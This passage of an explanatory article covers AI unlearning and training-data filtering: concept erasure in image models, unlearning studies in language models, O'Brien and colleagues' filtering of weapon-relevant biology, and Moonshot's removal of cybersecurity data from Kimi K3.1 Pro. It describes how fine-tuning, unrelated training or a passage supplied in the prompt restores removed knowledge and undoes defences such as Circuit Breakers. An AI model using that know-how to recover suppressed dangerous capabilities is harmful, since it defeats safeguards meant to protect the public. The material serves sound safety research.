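Pictures of other celebrities can't teach a model what a particular actor looks like, so the information about the forgotten faces must have survived the unlearning. The same reasoning applied to the unusual airplanes that a classifier recognised again without being shown them. Faces have a lot in common with one another, although Suriyakumar and colleagues call the new training "unrelated". This similarity may matter, because in their mathematical analysis of a simplified diffusion model, some of the concept must return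 whenever the new training changes the weights in directions that overlap with the forgotten ones.

Models edited with UCE, which calculates a single edit to the cross-attention layers instead of training them, barely changed in either test. This doesn't show that the faces are gone, because the edit might have broken the connection between names and faces too thoroughly for this particular training to restore it. UCE was also among four methods whose models, after the further training, sometimes drew an erased object when the prompt was for something else. One model that had forgotten automobiles drew one when prompted for an airplane.

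Erasing more concepts can have a similar effect. Deng and colleagues note that a model often reacquires concepts it had forgotten when developers apply methods designed for a single concept several times in a row.

*Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) classifies the outcomes of unlearning in language models by whether the model also lost other abilities and whether further training restores the forgotten material. The best outcome is a permanent loss that affects only the target. One case seemed to meet both conditions, but in most cases either further training restored the material or unlearning damaged the rest of the model.

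In one experiment, the model Yi-6B had an accuracy of 78.9% on the texts it was meant to forget. Gradient ascent, with a penalty for changing the model's other outputs, lowered this to between 66% and 71%, depending on the learning rate. One round of training on those texts brought it back to about 77%.

That recovery is weak evidence of a hidden trace, because Xu and colleagues had no retrained model to compare with. Retraining a large language model costs too much. Training on other texts also brought the material back, though more slowly, and this is stronger evidence. Xu and colleagues also found that small changes near the model's output can ruin its accuracy while leaving its internal features intact, much as the bias edit does in a classifier.

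### Leaving the data out before training

If a developer knows in advance what a model shouldn't learn, it can leave that material out of the training data. O'Brien and colleagues did this with biology that could help someone make a weapon. They trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text.

Their filter began with a list of key terms taken from about 24,000 documents on the subject. The stricter version removed every document containing at least two of the terms, which was 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of training. A looser version used a second model in the final stage to check the flagged documents and put harmless ones back. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

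The filtered models scored no better than chance on a test that made them rate each possible answer separately, so that they couldn't compare the options. O'Brien and colleagues found no loss of ability in other subjects. They then trained the models on texts about the forbidden subject for 10,000 steps, using about 300 million tokens, and the models still resisted learning it. They report that a few hundred steps or fewer can undo existing methods that work on a finished model. Training on ordinary encyclopedia articles didn't bring the knowledge out either, though it quickly undid Circuit Breakers, the method that turns a model's features away from their original directions.

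A likely reason for the difference is that a filtered model has to learn the subject, while an unlearned one may only need to start using knowledge it still has. The attack used about one token for every 1,800 in the original training, so someone with more text and computing power could presumably teach the filtered model much more.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried to strengthen the effect by adding documents with false information about the subject. This didn't work, and it often raised the filtered models' scores. They suspect the documents taught the models enough of the vocabulary to guess better. Training on wrong facts, like training on wrong labels for airplanes, can apparently keep a model focused on the subject it is not supposed to learn.

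### What a filter left of hacking

In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released the language model Kimi K3.1 Pro through its apps and said it would publish the weights by 4 November. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that the company removed cybersecurity-related data from the model's training but kept its general coding skills.

Moonshot measured the effect with a test of finding and exploiting flaws in real software. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results:

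| Model | Tasks solved (%) |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous model | 33.3 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7 |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But the released model still improved on K3 by 47.7 points, compared with 57.2 for the version without the cuts, so leaving out the material prevented only about a sixth of the gain.

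One explanation is that the model rebuilt the ability from other data. Finding a flaw in a program requires reading code closely, working out what it does in unusual cases, and testing guesses. Ordinary programming teaches all of this, so a model that gets much better at programming will probably get better at hacking too. It would then be like the classifier that could recognise airplanes by what it had learned from birds and ships. Bogen and colleagues describe the same problem in chemistry, where a high-school course contains enough to derive the formulas of some toxic molecules.

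Another explanation is that the filtering began too late in training. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, writes that Moonshot removed the security data from two later stages of training and built the new model on the same base as K3. The base may have learned about security before the filtering began, and the later training may have taught the model to use that knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues filtered from the start of training, so the two results aren't directly comparable. To separate the explanations, someone would have to train a model of this size from scratch without the security data.

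Whether the cuts succeeded depends on their purpose. AsiaOne quotes Moonshot as aiming not to release weights that "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". A score below a rival open model's is consistent with that aim. If Moonshot had wanted a model that can't hack, 81% would be a clear failure.

Filtering has worked better for the biology questions, probably because answering them mostly requires facts. If only a few papers report the result of an experiment, a model that wasn't trained on them can't work it out from a general textbook. Hacking is more of a skill, and many kinds of harmless data help to teach it. A filter strong enough to keep a model from learning to hack might have to remove much of the programming data, and Moonshot wanted a model that was good at programming.

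A model that lacks a fact can still use it if the prompt supplies it. When O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models a passage that contained the answer, the models used it well. Adding Circuit Breakers prevented this, but no defence they tested worked when an attacker both trained the model on the subject and supplied the passage. A company that runs a model on its own computers can check what users put in and what comes out, but it can't check either when other people run the published weights themselves.
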